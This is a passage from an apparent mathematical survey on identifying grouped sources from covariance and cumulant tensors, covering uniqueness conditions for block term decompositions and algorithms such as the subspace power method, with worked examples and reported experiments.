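For covariances, the B_r together have D rows and L₁ + … + L_R columns. These columns can be independent only if the dimensions add up to at most D, so the theorem does not apply to any overcomplete mixture.

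### Allowing more dimensions than measurements

Two terms can always exchange material, since

E₁ ⊗ w₁ + E₂ ⊗ w₂ = (E₁ + cE₂) ⊗ w₁ + E₂ ⊗ (w₂ − cw₁)

for every number c. Normally the exchange is harmless, because E₁ + cE₂ has too high a rank to count as a block. Uniqueness therefore requires that every combination of two or more of the E_r have a higher rank than any block in it. De Lathauwer showed that this condition is also sufficient if the vectors w_r are linearly independent, and Yang (2013), in *On Partial and Generic Uniqueness of Block Term Tensor Decompositions*, gives a new proof. The reason is the span argument from the section on counting: the slices span the same space as the E_r, so every rival block must be a low-rank matrix in that space.

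Overlapping groups can violate the condition. Let E₁ be the sum of b₁b₁ᵀ, b₂b₂ᵀ and b₃b₃ᵀ, and let E₂ be the same sum with b₄ in place of b₃. Both have rank three, but E₁ − E₂ = b₃b₃ᵀ − b₄b₄ᵀ has rank two. Domanov and De Lathauwer use blocks of this form as an example and find exactly three decompositions. The two incorrect decompositions each contain a multiple of E₁ − E₂, which cannot be a covariance because it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Requiring every block to be a covariance therefore leaves only the correct decomposition.

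For generic blocks, we can check uniqueness by counting conditions. The n₁ by n₂ matrices of rank at most L satisfy (n₁ − L)(n₂ − L) independent conditions. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that a decomposition into R generic blocks of equal rank L is unique if R is at most this number and there are at least R slices. For planes (L = 2) and 10 by 10 slices, the theorem covers up to 64 blocks.

That theorem assumes that B_r and C_r are unrelated, whereas the slices of a covariance tensor are symmetric. Symmetric 10 by 10 matrices form a space of only 55 dimensions, so 64 of them cannot be linearly independent. For symmetric slices, the generalised trisecant lemma, in the form that Johnston and colleagues quote, allows as many blocks as there are independent constraints on a symmetric matrix of rank at most L. This number is (D − L)(D − L + 1)/2, which is 36 for planes in ten measurements. Exact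 covariances from 36 or more conditions therefore determine 36 generic planes, with 72 dimensions in total. For L = 1 the formula gives 45, the limit that Wang and Seigal found for single directions.

A generic theorem can fail for the mixture at hand, so it is useful to have conditions that one can check. One is an analogue of Kruskal's criterion. For blocks of equal size, suppose that any k of the vectors w_r are linearly independent, and that the same holds for the columns of any k′ of the B_r and any k″ of the C_r. If the w_r are all independent, the decomposition is unique when

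k + k′ + k″ ≥ 2R + 2.

With ten measurements, the columns of any five generic planes are independent, so k′ = k″ = 5. With eight conditions and eight planes, both sides equal 18. This criterion applies unchanged to covariances because it doesn't assume that B_r and C_r are unrelated.

### Isolating one group at a time

Domanov and De Lathauwer also remove the full-rank condition in a way that leads to an algorithm. Choose a vector f and multiply every slice by it. The results form a matrix

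(E₁f)w₁ᵀ + … + (E_Rf)w_Rᵀ.

If f makes E_rf zero for all but one r, this matrix has rank one and reveals the corresponding w_r. The method finds such an f by turning the rank-one conditions into linear equations, as FOOBI does. For covariances, only one group then contributes to fᵀx, which is a combination of the measurements.

Such an f exists only if the other groups together don't span all D dimensions. With generic groups, the total dimension can exceed D by at most one less than the dimension of the smallest group, so the method handles five planes with nine measurements but not with eight. But it can work with very few conditions. For example, the covariances of 15 measurements under three conditions determine six generic groups with dimensions 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, which total 16.

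Much larger excesses are possible when only one of the matrix modes is short. For example, suppose a data tensor with 8 sensors, 50 times and 8 trials consists of single directions and one block of rank (2, 2, 1). The earlier theorems guarantee uniqueness for up to 8 terms, and Domanov and De Lathauwer raise this limit to 48. Together, 48 terms occupy 49 of the 50 dimensions in the time mode, so they are heavily overcomplete in the sensor mode, which has only 8. Their algorithm can compute up to 39 terms.

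Grouping terms into blocks can restore uniqueness. A generic 3 by 5 by 3 tensor made of five rank-one terms has exactly six decompositions. If two of the five terms share their vector in the third mode, they merge into one block of rank (2, 2, 1), and Domanov and De Lathauwer show that the resulting decomposition is unique.

### What can be computed efficiently

The method of Johnston and colleagues for finding points of a variety in a subspace also applies to (r, r, 1) terms. The variety now consists of the matrices of rank at most r, and its equations are the minors of size r + 1. For n by n slices and r = 2, the method provably recovers a generic decomposition in polynomial time if there are at least R slices and

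R ≤ [n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6]² / [n²(n² + 1)].

For 10 by 10 slices, the right side is about 1.4, so the guarantee covers only one term, which is too few to be useful. For 100 by 100 slices, it covers 261. For n by n slices, the bound grows like n²/36, compared with n² for uniqueness. A polynomial-time computation can still be slow because, with 261 terms, the linear system has about three million unknowns.

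The constant is probably low more because of the proof method than because of the problem itself. Domanov and De Lathauwer list an earlier eigenvalue method that works whenever a certain matrix has full column rank. For 10 by 10 slices, this matrix has at least as many rows as columns for up to 43 planes, and nobody has reported a size that meets this requirement where the generic matrix lacks full column rank.

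The table gives the limits for generic planes with unsymmetric slices. Every row except the first also requires at least R slices.

| Result | 10 by 10 slices | 100 by 100 slices |
|---|---|---|
| De Lathauwer's basic theorem | 5 | 50 |
| Analogue of Kruskal's criterion | 8 | 98 |
| Efficient recovery, proved (Johnston and colleagues) | 1 | 261 |
| Efficient recovery, if the matrix has full column rank | 43 | 5,392 |
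| Unique decomposition (Domanov and De Lathauwer) | 64 | 9,604 |

### Uniqueness from tangent spaces

Yang uses algebraic geometry to study generic uniqueness. The possible first-order changes to a block that preserve its multilinear rank form a linear space, called the tangent space at that block. By Terracini's lemma, the tangent space at a generic sum of blocks is the sum of the tangent spaces at the individual blocks. If the dimension of this sum equals the total of the individual dimensions, the blocks can't vary continuously without changing their sum, and a generic sum has finitely many decompositions.

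Proving that a decomposition is unique requires more than proving that there are finitely many. Suppose that the same tensor has a second decomposition. The tangent space at the tensor is then also the sum of the tangent spaces at the second decomposition's blocks, so it contains each of them. If the original blocks are the only ones whose tangent spaces it contains, the decomposition is unique. This test works for blocks of any multilinear rank.

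For (L, L, 1) terms, Yang uses it to prove uniqueness for two blocks under a parameter-count condition, and for R blocks under conditions that include full column rank in one of the matrix modes. Two examples with larger cores show what can go wrong.

In the first, two blocks of rank (2, 3, 6) lie in a 3 by 5 by 11 tensor. Two planes in three dimensions share a line, and so do two three-dimensional subspaces in five dimensions and two six-dimensional subspaces in eleven. Let a, b and c be vectors along these lines. Both blocks can include the term a ⊗ b ⊗ c, and we can move any multiple of it from one to the other, so there are infinitely many decompositions. Moving it changes only the cores. Yang finds exactly one degree of freedom, and this exchange accounts for it, so no continuous change can alter the subspaces. This non-uniqueness may not matter to someone who wants only the subspaces.

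The second example has two blocks of rank (2, 2, 2) in a 4 by 4 by 4 tensor. The tangent spaces are independent, so the tensor has finitely many decompositions, but it has more than one. A generic 2 by 2 by 2 core is a sum of two rank-one terms over the complex numbers, so the tensor is a sum of four such terms, and we can pair them up in three ways, each of which gives different subspaces.

Third cumulants have the same problem, as Garrote-López and Stephenson's example of four directions in two pairs shows. Such examples are common because a generic cubic polynomial in two variables is a sum of two cubes, although if some of the cubes are complex, only one pairing gives real blocks. The fourth cumulant is safer because a generic core in the plane needs three fourth powers, and three lines taken from two different planes generally do not lie in a single plane.

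### A count that fails

Domanov and De Lathauwer give an example where the parameter count is misleading. Three blocks of rank (3, 3, 1) in an 8 by 7 by 2 tensor have 111 parameters, fewer than the tensor's 112 entries. The tensor still has infinitely many decompositions, with at least two free parameters.

A dimension count explains the two free parameters. Some combination of the two slices cancels any given block, leaving a matrix of rank at most 6 made from the other two blocks. A generic 8 by 7 matrix has rank 7, and requiring rank at most 6 imposes two conditions. We can choose the ratio in which the slices are combined, which removes one of these, so each block imposes one condition on the tensor. Tensors of this form therefore make up a set of dimension at most 112 − 3 = 109, and at least 111 − 109 = 2 of the decomposition's parameters stay free. The vectors w_r are still unique,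 so the tensor determines how the strength of each group changes between the slices but not the subspaces.

This is a counterexample to the part of Yang's main theorem that guarantees finitely many decompositions. The proof compares tangent spaces one vector w_r at a time, which isn't valid when there are more blocks than slices. The uniqueness conditions I described above don't depend on that part of the theorem.

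### Why cumulants need separate counts

A cumulant block usually occupies L dimensions in every mode, so none of the theorems on (L, L, 1) terms apply to it directly. If we fix the last two indices of the fourth cumulant, the slice has the form

A₁M₁A₁ᵀ + … + A_RM_RA_Rᵀ,

where each small matrix M_r changes shape from slice to slice and not only in scale. For a source on a circle, M_r runs through all symmetric 2 by 2 matrices. One could write this block as three terms of rank at most (2, 2, 1) in the same plane, but any combination of their matrices also has rank at most two, so the terms would not be unique.

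Counting gives a first ceiling. In terms of binomial coefficients C(n, k), the fourth cumulant has C(D + 3, 4) distinct entries. Each block takes L(D − L) numbers for its subspace and C(L + 3, 4) for its core, so the number of blocks must satisfy

R ≤ C(D + 3, 4) / [L(D − L) + C(L + 3, 4)].

For planes in ten measurements this is 715/(16 + 5), or 34.

The flattened cumulant gives a lower ceiling. Its rank is at most C(D + 1, 2), and a generic block of dimension L accounts for C(L + 1, 2) of that, so the blocks can contribute independently only if

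R ≤ C(D + 1, 2) / C(L + 1, 2).

For planes in ten measurements, this limit is 55/3, which rounds down to 18. Any method that separates the blocks using the outputs of the flattened cumulant can separate at most that many.

| Dimension L of each group, D = 10 | Ceiling from counting parameters | Ceiling from flattening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 55 |
| 2 | 34 | 18 |
| 3 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |

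Staying within the parameter ceiling is necessary for uniqueness but not sufficient. For single directions, the corresponding count is almost always right, by a theorem that Chiantini and colleagues completed, but the theorem doesn't cover blocks. Two planes in three dimensions have 14 parameters and the cumulant has 15 entries, yet the decomposition isn't unique. The planes share a line, and if v lies along that line, a multiple of v^⊗4 can move from one block to the other without changing their sum.

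The planes themselves remain unique. In suitable coordinates they are b₃ = 0 and b₁ = 0, and for generic cores the outputs of the flattened cumulant are exactly the symmetric matrices whose (1, 3) entry is zero. A matrix bbᵀ is one of these if and only if b₁b₃ = 0, that is, when b lies in one of the two planes.

### A test for symmetric blocks

The span argument for directions extends to subspaces. Let V₁, …, V_R be subspaces of dimension L, and let S be the span of all matrices uuᵀ with u in one of them. Assume that the R blocks contribute independent spaces to S and that each flattened core is invertible, so the range of the flattened cumulant is S. We then test whether S contains a matrix bbᵀ for some b outside every V_r.

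If S contains no squares of vectors outside the subspaces V_r, the decomposition into R blocks of dimension L is unique. The squares from any R rival subspaces would also have to span S, because they must produce the same outputs and their span cannot have more dimensions than S. Every vector in a rival subspace would then lie in one of the V_r. A subspace covered by finitely many others must lie inside one of them, and since the dimensions are equal, the two coincide. Once we know the subspaces, linear equations determine the cores.

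Wang and Seigal's criterion for single directions can be used to construct mixtures that pass the uniqueness check. Let D = Lm, and let B be the m by L matrix formed from the D entries of a vector b. Let c₁, …, c_R be columns of length m that satisfy the criterion and have linearly independent squares, and let V_r consist of all matrices c_ruᵀ. In such a mixture, each of the m measurements is a vector, equal to a combination of R vector sources with scalar coefficients.

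Suppose bbᵀ is in S. Then for every vector w of length L, the matrix (Bw)(Bw)ᵀ is a combination of the c_rc_rᵀ, so by the criterion Bw is a multiple of some c_r. The vectors Bw form a subspace, and a subspace contained in finitely many lines is a single line or zero. Hence B = c_ruᵀ for some r and u, and b lies in V_r.

The criterion holds for up to m(m − 1)/2 generic columns. With ten measurements and two-dimensional subspaces, m is 5, so ten planes pass the test, with 20 dimensions in total. These planes have a special form, but the result extends to almost every set of ten planes. At each solution, the equations also rule out every first-order change that moves out of V_r, so no new solution can split off when we move the planes slightly. Since polynomial equations define the exceptional sets, a result that holds near one example also holds generically.

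That leaves a gap between ten planes and the upper limits of 18 and 34. The argument relies on one convenient family of examples, so the test may still work beyond ten.

### Three planes in five dimensions

The test can fail well below both ceilings. With five measurements, counting parameters allows six planes and flattening allows five. Three already cause trouble.

For three general planes in five dimensions, we can choose coordinates in which

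- V₁ is spanned by e₁ and e₂,
- V₂ is spanned by e₃ and e₄,
- V₃ is spanned by e₁ + e₃ and e₅.

This is because V₁ and V₂ together span four dimensions, and V₃ must meet that space in a line. A vector along the line is the sum of a vector e₁ in V₁ and a vector e₃ in V₂.

Let W be the plane spanned by e₁ and e₃. It meets V₁ along e₁, V₂ along e₃ and V₃ along e₁ + e₃. If a quadratic form bᵀQb vanishes on V₁, V₂ and V₃, then on W it is a quadratic form in two variables that vanishes in three different directions, so it vanishes on all of W. Since this is true for every such Q, S contains bbᵀ for every b in W.

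There are no other solutions. The quadratic equations that hold on the three planes are

b₁b₄ = 0, b₂b₃ = 0, b₂b₄ = 0, b₂b₅ = 0, b₄b₅ = 0, (b₁ − b₃)b₅ = 0.

If b₅ is nonzero, then b₂ = b₄ = 0 and b₁ = b₃, which gives V₃. If b₅ = 0, a nonzero b₂ gives V₁, a nonzero b₄ gives V₂, and b₂ = b₄ = 0 gives W. So an algorithm that searches S for planes will return four, although the mixture has three.

The decomposition is still unique. The squares from V₁, V₂ and V₃ span nine dimensions, so with invertible cores the flattened cumulant has rank 9. Any other set of three planes must also come from the four candidates, so it would include W. But W shares a line with each of the others, so the squares from any three candidates that include W span only seven dimensions, too few for rank 9. An analyst can discard W by checking ranks, or by noticing that it is the only candidate that meets the other three.

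This particular accident needs exactly five dimensions. In six or more, no plane meets three general planes, because the three are independent.

### Three planes in four dimensions

In four dimensions the test gives almost no information, and whether the planes are unique depends on the cores. If we split the four measurements into two pairs, three general planes have the form (u, 0), (0, u) and (u, u) in suitable coordinates, where u runs through all vectors with two entries. The space S has nine of the ten available dimensions, so only one quadratic equation remains. It holds for (y, z) whenever y and z are collinear, so every plane of the form (αu, βu) passes the test.

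To see what the cumulant adds, write t = (p, q). As a polynomial, the cumulant is f₁(p) + f₂(q) + f₃(p + q), where each f_k is a quartic that describes one core. At p = λu and q = μu this becomes

λ⁴f₁(u) + μ⁴f₂(u) + (λ + μ)⁴f₃(u).

If the three quartics are linearly independent, we can combine the values at several u to isolate λ⁴. Three alternative planes (α_ku, β_ku) would then have to give λ⁴ as a combination of the powers (α_kλ + β_kμ)⁴. Up to five such powers are linearly independent if no two of the forms are proportional, so one of the three forms must be proportional to λ, and its plane is (u, 0). The same argument recovers the other two planes. The equation also allows a second family of planes, (λu, μu) with u fixed, but three of those can reproduce the cumulant only if f₁, f₂ and f₃ lie in the span of three fourth powers, which is false for generic cores. Sets that mix the two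 families span too few dimensions.

So the fourth cumulant determines three generic planar sources in four measurements, but it fails if the three quartics coincide. Suppose that s₁, s₂ and s₃ are independent and uniform on the unit circle, and the measurements are the pairs s₁ + s₃ and s₂ + s₃. This is the coin example with circles in place of coins. The matrix B from the first section again gives the same covariance and fourth cumulant, now with the planes (u, 2u), (2u, u) and (u, −u). The subspaces themselves are ambiguous here, even though there are only as many planes as the ceilings allow and at least as many equations as unknowns.

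### Squares of quadratic forms

If a group is spherically symmetric in some basis, as circular sources are, its fourth cumulant is a multiple of (tᵀE_rt)², where E_r has rank L. Decomposing the cumulant then means writing a quartic polynomial as a sum of squares of quadratic forms.

Without a limit on the rank, this is hopeless at order four, because

q₁² + q₂² = ½(q₁ + q₂)² + ½(q₁ − q₂)²

for any two quadratic forms. If q₁ and q₂ have rank L and D is at least 2L, however, their sum and difference generically have rank 2L and do not qualify as blocks. The low rank prevents the rotation, just as it does for vectors, whose squares have rank one.

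The same polynomials arise from mixtures of R Gaussians with mean zero. If component r has probability π_r and covariance E_r, and q_r(t) = tᵀE_rt, then the second moment of tᵀx is Σ_r π_rq_r(t) and the fourth moment is 3 Σ_r π_rq_r(t)². When each E_r has rank L, every sample lies in one of R subspaces, and the fourth moment, not the cumulant, is a sum of blocks.

If the covariances have full rank, these two moments never determine the components. Applying the same small rotation to the list of forms √π_r q_r and to the list of numbers √π_r changes neither moment. The new probabilities still add up to one, and the new covariances remain positive definite. The sixth moment is fifteen times the sum of the π_r q_r³, which such a rotation generally changes, so it can provide information that the fourth does not.

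## Computing the subspaces when their number and sizes are unknown

We can compute the span S of all squares uuᵀ, with u in one of the subspaces, from the flattened fourth cumulant without knowing the number of subspaces or their dimensions. *Subspace Power Method for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition and Generalized PCA* (Kileel and Pereira, 2019) uses S to recover the subspaces one at a time. Its algorithm searches S for a single square bbᵀ, finds the subspace that contains b, subtracts the corresponding block from the tensor and repeats the search on what remains. The algorithm can handle overcomplete mixtures, whereas most other methods that estimate the number and sizes of the groups require the dimensions to add up to at most D.

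### Finding one subspace at a time

The eigenvectors of the flattened tensor with nonzero eigenvalues form a basis of S. With this basis we can compute P(M), the matrix in S that is closest to a given symmetric matrix M. For a unit vector b, the squared length of P(bbᵀ) is at most 1, and it equals 1 exactly when bbᵀ lies in S. Finding a point of one of the subspaces therefore means maximising

f(b) = ‖P(bbᵀ)‖²

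over all unit vectors. The algorithm starts from a random b and repeatedly replaces it with

P(bbᵀ)b + ½b,

rescaled to length one. The first term is one step of the ordinary power method for the leading eigenvector of P(bbᵀ). The second term shortens the step enough that f never decreases.

As an example, suppose the subspaces are two perpendicular planes in four dimensions. We can write b = (p, q), where p holds the first two entries and q the last two, and let the planes be q = 0 and p = 0. Then S consists of the matrices whose entries linking the two pairs are zero, and each iteration multiplies p by |p|² + ½ and q by |q|² + ½, then rescales b. The longer part grows and the shorter one shrinks. If |p|² starts at 0.60, its next values are 0.69, 0.83, 0.95 and 0.99, so b moves into the first plane. The direction of p never changes, so the random start alone determines which point in the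 plane b reaches.

We next find the whole subspace that contains this point. Every symmetric matrix Q perpendicular to S gives an equation bᵀQb = 0 that holds on all the subspaces. Differentiating these equations at the point b gives linear equations (Qb)ᵀc = 0 for the directions c in which we can move without violating them. The solutions form the subspace that contains b. In the example, the equations set the product of any entry of p with any entry of q to zero. At a point with q = 0, their derivatives require the last two entries of c to be zero, which gives the first plane.

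To subtract the block, let C be the flattened tensor, and let the columns of G be a basis for the symmetric matrices built from the new subspace, written as vectors. The flattened core is then

(GᵀC⁺G)⁻¹,

where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C. It is the only core whose removal lowers the rank of C by the full L(L + 1)/2. The algorithm stops when the rank reaches zero. The number of passes gives R, and the size of each solution space gives the dimension of that group.

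Kileel and Pereira prove that the iteration converges from every starting point. From almost every starting point, it converges to a point where f has no direction of increase up to second order. Such a point can be a local maximum with f below 1, in which case the algorithm discards it and tries another random start.

### What the flattening rank leaves open

The search is necessary because the rank of the flattened tensor doesn't determine the grouping. A rank of 180, for example, could come from 180 lines, 60 planes or 30 three-dimensional subspaces, and allowing mixtures gives 961 combinations in total. The total dimension of the sources ranges from 90, if they are all three-dimensional subspaces, to 180, if they are all lines.

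The correct combination depends on how the squares are arranged within S. If u lies in a plane, turning it slightly within that plane gives other squares in S near uuᵀ, whereas the square of a single direction is isolated. The derivative step measures this difference.

### Conditions on the subspaces

For an exact fourth-order tensor, the algorithm returns the correct subspaces under these conditions:

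- The flattened core of every group is invertible, so the flattened tensor reveals all of S.
- S contains no square bbᵀ with b outside the subspaces.
- At the points that the search returns, the derivatives of the equations leave only the subspace itself.
- The squares from different groups are linearly independent. In particular, no two subspaces share a line.

Generic cores satisfy the first condition, but the core of the three dependent coins whose values form a tetrahedron does not. When flattened, it has rank 3 instead of 6, so the algorithm returns three lines instead of one three-dimensional group.

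The second condition is the uniqueness test from the previous section. Kileel and Pereira say it is subtle to check for blocks, even when the subspaces are generic.

If the second condition fails, the algorithm can return a wrong answer that fits the cumulant exactly. Suppose, in the example of three planes in five dimensions, that S also contains the squares from a fourth plane W and that the sources are circular. Each source's fourth cumulant also fits three lines 60 degrees apart in its plane, and we can choose one of them to lie in W. Doing this for all three sources puts three lines in W and leaves two in each true plane. A search that reaches W first will subtract a block there and then find the other six lines, so it returns one plane and six lines instead of three planes. A search that reaches one of the true planes first finds all three, so repeating the computation from several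 random starts can expose the problem.

Kileel and Pereira point out that an analyst who doesn't know the subspaces can't check these conditions beforehand. They suggest starting at order four and moving to orders six, eight and so on until the method succeeds. At order 2n, the algorithm looks for n-th powers instead of squares and uses equations of degree n instead of quadratic ones.

A high enough order always removes the false solutions. If b lies outside all R subspaces, then for each subspace there is a linear function that is zero on it but not at b. The product of these functions has degree R and is zero on every subspace but not at b, so it rules b out. Order 2R is therefore enough, and the sixth cumulant rules out W in the example with three planes. Kileel and Pereira call this bound pessimistic. For 40 subspaces the bound is order 80, but in their experiments order four was enough.

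Raising the tensor's order greatly increases the computation required. With 40 measurements, the flattened tensor acts on a space of dimension 820 at order four and 11,480 at order six.

### Tests on exact tensors

The main test of the block version used 40 random subspaces in 40 dimensions: 20 planes and 20 three-dimensional subspaces. The sources had 100 dimensions in total, and the flattened tensor had rank 180. The algorithm decomposed the tensor in 0.22 seconds on a laptop. The search averaged 42 iterations per subspace, with no restarts, and the result matched the tensor to within about 10⁻¹². Decomposing a sixth-order tensor built from 16 subspaces in 16 dimensions also took 0.22 seconds.

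This is strong evidence that the algorithm can handle overcomplete blocks, but the test was not close to the method's limits, because a rank of 180 is 22% of the 820 dimensions available. Each of the two results also comes from a single tensor with random subspaces and random cores.

Kileel and Pereira tested how many single directions the search can handle. With 20 measurements, they varied the number of directions from 120 to 200 and ran the search 10,000 times at each value. With fewer than 140 directions, every run ended at a true direction. The success rate was at least 99.8% between 140 and 160 and 98.5% at 170, then collapsed between 170 and 190. With more than 190 directions, the span contains additional squares. For the same number of measurements, counting equations limits FOOBI to 163 directions, while the fourth cumulant determines up to 442.

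They conjecture that the search succeeds with high probability for random directions as long as J is below a fixed fraction of D²/2. The search can fail for some mixtures and starting points, because they also found five directions in four dimensions for which f has a local maximum below 1.

Similar directions slow the search. With 40 measurements and 200 random directions, the search took 45 iterations per direction. The count rose to 214 when the average correlation between directions was one half. When all the directions had only positive entries, the search took 618 iterations, and the algorithm had to restart nine times.

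### Noise in the tensor

A cumulant tensor estimated from data has a flattening of full rank, because sampling errors replace the zero eigenvalues with small nonzero ones. The analyst then has to choose a cutoff to separate the true nonzero eigenvalues from those caused by sampling error. This choice fixes the dimension of S before the search begins, so a mistake affects every subspace the search finds. Kileel and Pereira leave the best way to choose the cutoff as an open problem.

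Kileel and Pereira tested the effect of noise by adding Gaussian errors to the entries of a tensor built from 20 single directions in ten dimensions. The error in the decomposed tensor was on average 9.1 times the standard deviation of the noise for the subspace power method, 13.7 times for FOOBI and 7.9 times for Tensorlab, a MATLAB package that fits all the terms together by least squares. In a separate speed test, the subspace power method was about 20 times faster than Tensorlab. They therefore suggest using the subspace power method to find the number of terms and a first estimate, and Tensorlab to refine that estimate.

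This comparison gives little evidence of how well blocks can be recovered from samples. It covers only single directions, and fewer than half as many as the method can handle with ten measurements. Also, unlike the added noise, the errors in an estimated cumulant are correlated, because every entry is estimated from the same samples.

### Samples that each lie in one subspace

The experiments of Kileel and Pereira with sampled data use a different model, in which each sample lies in only one of the subspaces. A random index k picks group k with probability π_k, and the observation is x = A_ks_k. Recovering the subspaces from such data is called generalised principal component analysis. The average of x^⊗d over all samples is the weighted average over the groups:

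E[x^⊗d] = π₁ A₁ • E[s₁^⊗d] + … + π_R A_R • E[s_R^⊗d].

The moments of this union-of-subspaces model therefore have the same block form as the cumulants of the mixing model, and the same algorithm can decompose them.

Whether to use moments or cumulants depends on the model. Suppose that x is (±1, 0) or (0, ±1), each with probability 1/4. Every sample lies on one of two lines, and the moment E[x₁²x₂²] is zero, as the block form requires. The corresponding cumulant is 0 − ½·½ = −1/4, so the cumulant tensor is not a sum of one block per line. If x₁ and x₂ are instead independent and each is ±1 with equal probability, the cumulant is zero and the moment is 1, so only the cumulant tensor has the block form.

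The two models become similar when sources are independent but very rarely active. If J sources of variance one are each active with probability p, the fourth moment of their sum is J/p + 3J(J − 1). The first term comes from individual sources and the second from pairs. The ratio of the second term to the first is 3(J − 1)p, or about three times the average number of active sources. With 100 sources and p = 0.01, only one source is active on average, but pairs still contribute about three times as much as individual sources. The moments are close to block form only if most samples contain no active source.

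The union model also differs from the mixing model in these ways:

- Gaussian sources cause no difficulty, because their fourth moments are not zero.
- Gaussian measurement noise does change the moments, so the analyst must know or estimate its variance and subtract its effect.
- Once the subspaces are known, we can usually recover the source behind each observation, even if the dimensions add up to more than D. We find the subspace that contains the observation and invert A_k on it.

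Kileel and Pereira tested the method on 20 random three-dimensional subspaces in 20 dimensions. The samples were Gaussian within each subspace, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. They corrected the fourth moment for this noise and decomposed it. As the number of samples N grew from 100 to 100,000, the error in the estimated subspaces fell in proportion to 1/√N. This result is better evidence than results on exact tensors, because it includes sampling error in an overcomplete case, with 60 source dimensions in a 20-dimensional space. The experiment doesn't test the mixing model, where several groups are active at once.

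In a second experiment, they drew 300 points from each of two three-dimensional subspaces in six dimensions and assigned every point to the nearest estimated subspace. The method misclassified fewer points than two earlier algebraic algorithms and tolerated more noise. The subspaces' dimensions add up to six, so this case is not overcomplete.

### Separating groups by eigenvalues

Joint block diagonalisation starts from several matrices C₁, …, C_m that share the form

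C_i = AΣ_iAᵀ,

where each Σ_i is block diagonal with one block per group. The matrices can be covariances from different stretches of a recording or slices of a cumulant. Most algorithms for this problem need to know the block sizes. Cai and Li (2020), in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, treat the case where they are unknown and look for the decomposition with the most blocks.

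The method looks for a matrix X that satisfies C_iX = XᵀC_i for every i. If A is invertible, one solution is the matrix whose transpose multiplies every vector in the k-th subspace by a number c_k. As in De Lathauwer's basic theorem, the eigenvalues separate the subspaces, and their multiplicities give the dimensions.

To find a split, the algorithm chooses the solution X that minimises the trace of X⁴, with the trace of X fixed at zero and that of X² at the size of the matrix. This solution almost surely has just two distinct eigenvalues, so it divides the space into two parts. The algorithm then repeats this on each part until no further split is possible.

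Cai and Li also give a test for whether the answer is unique. It requires that no block can be split further and that no two blocks have statistics so similar that one can mix them without destroying the block structure. They prove that the method finds the correct number and sizes of the blocks from noisy matrices if the noise is small enough. The limit on the noise depends on how close the blocks are to violating either requirement. In one experiment, the method separated three three-dimensional sources from nine mixtures, using 6,000 noiseless samples.

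The approach doesn't extend to overcomplete mixtures, because eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are linearly independent. In the example with three coins and two measurements, all three columns would have to be eigenvectors of the same 2 by 2 matrix. Only multiples of the identity have three eigenvectors in different directions, and these have a single eigenvalue. The method would therefore return one two-dimensional group instead of three sources, with no sign of an error.

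A year later, Cai and Li published a blind block term decomposition that applies the same idea directly to tensors. It looks for one matrix per mode such that multiplying the tensor by any of these matrices in its own mode gives the same result. The eigenvalues of the matrices fall into clusters, one for each block.

In tests on 30 by 30 by 30 tensors made of 3 by 3 by 3 blocks, with a relative noise level of 0.1%, the method found the correct structure in all 20 runs with two, four, six or eight blocks, but in only 40% of runs with ten. Ten blocks fill all 30 dimensions, so the method became unreliable even before the decomposition was overcomplete.

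In another test, with three blocks of size 3 by 4 by 5, the method of Cai and Li had an error close to the noise level without being given the block sizes. Two of Tensorlab's optimisation routines were given the sizes but still ended with relative errors of about 0.3. An eigenvalue method can therefore be much more reliable than a general search when the groups are independent enough for it to apply.

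### Fitting blocks by least squares

Least-squares methods don't require the subspaces to be independent. *Block-Term Tensor Decomposition* (Rontogiannis, Kofidis and Giampouras, 2020) reviews these methods for the (L, L, 1) terms B_rC_rᵀ ⊗ w_r of the previous section. If all the C_r and w_r are fixed, finding the best B_r is a linear least-squares problem. Alternating least squares solves this problem, then does the same for the C_r and the w_r, and repeats.

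Each step reduces the misfit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop far from the best fit. For real tensors, a best fit with the given block sizes may not exist. The analyst also has to supply the number and sizes of the blocks. According to Rontogiannis and colleagues, choosing blocks that are too large seems to do little harm to the separation in applications. Choosing too many blocks is more serious because it splits real sources.

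Their own method estimates both the number and sizes of the groups. It starts with more and larger blocks than necessary and adds a penalty with two parts. One part pushes whole blocks to zero, and the other removes unnecessary columns from the blocks that remain. The estimates are the number of blocks left and the number of columns in each.

In simulations with five blocks, the method started from ten blocks of size ten. When the signal had 100 times the power of the noise, the median relative squared error was 0.0004, compared with 0.0561 for alternating least squares, which was given the correct number of blocks. The two methods took about the same time.

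Rontogiannis and colleagues also tested a mildly overcomplete case, an 18 by 18 by 10 tensor with three blocks of dimensions 9, 7 and 5. The blocks have 21 dimensions in total, three more than either matrix mode. The decomposition is unique because any combination of two or more blocks has rank at least 12, more than the rank of the largest block. The method recovered the number of blocks and their sizes in most of the 100 trials, so it can work beyond the range of the eigenvalue methods. However, an excess of three dimensions is small compared with the excess of 60 in the exact test of the subspace power method. The results also depend on the penalty weight, which Rontogiannis and colleagues set by a rule of thumb that requires an estimate of the noise.

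The table compares the methods.

| Method | Input | Number and sizes of groups | Overcomplete mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace power method (Kileel and Pereira) | Symmetric tensor of even order | Estimated | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Joint block diagonalisation (Cai and Li) | Set of matrices | Estimated | No |
| Blind block term decomposition (Cai and Li) | Tensor of order three or more | Estimated | No |
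| Alternating least squares | Tensor with (L, L, 1) terms | Supplied by the analyst | Possible, without a guarantee |
| Two-level penalty (Rontogiannis and colleagues) | Tensor with (L, L, 1) terms | Estimated from upper bounds | Worked in one mild case |

### Other symmetries and several datasets

The subspace power method assumes that all modes of the tensor are interchangeable. This is true of a cumulant but not, for example, of a stack of covariance matrices from different conditions, where only the first two modes are interchangeable. *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (Wang, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to tensors with any pattern of symmetry.

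Wang and colleagues flatten the tensor, compute an orthonormal basis for the column space and stack the basis elements into a new tensor. Each term of the original decomposition corresponds to a set of singular vectors of the new tensor with singular value one. A power iteration can find these vectors, and the method then subtracts the corresponding term and searches for the next one. They report that the method is more accurate and faster than existing algorithms on noisy tensors.

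The extension recovers rank-one terms rather than blocks, so it doesn't solve the grouping problem. The maximum number of terms it allows also depends strongly on the tensor's order. With ten entries per mode, the maximum is 81 for a fourth-order tensor without symmetry but only ten for a third-order tensor.

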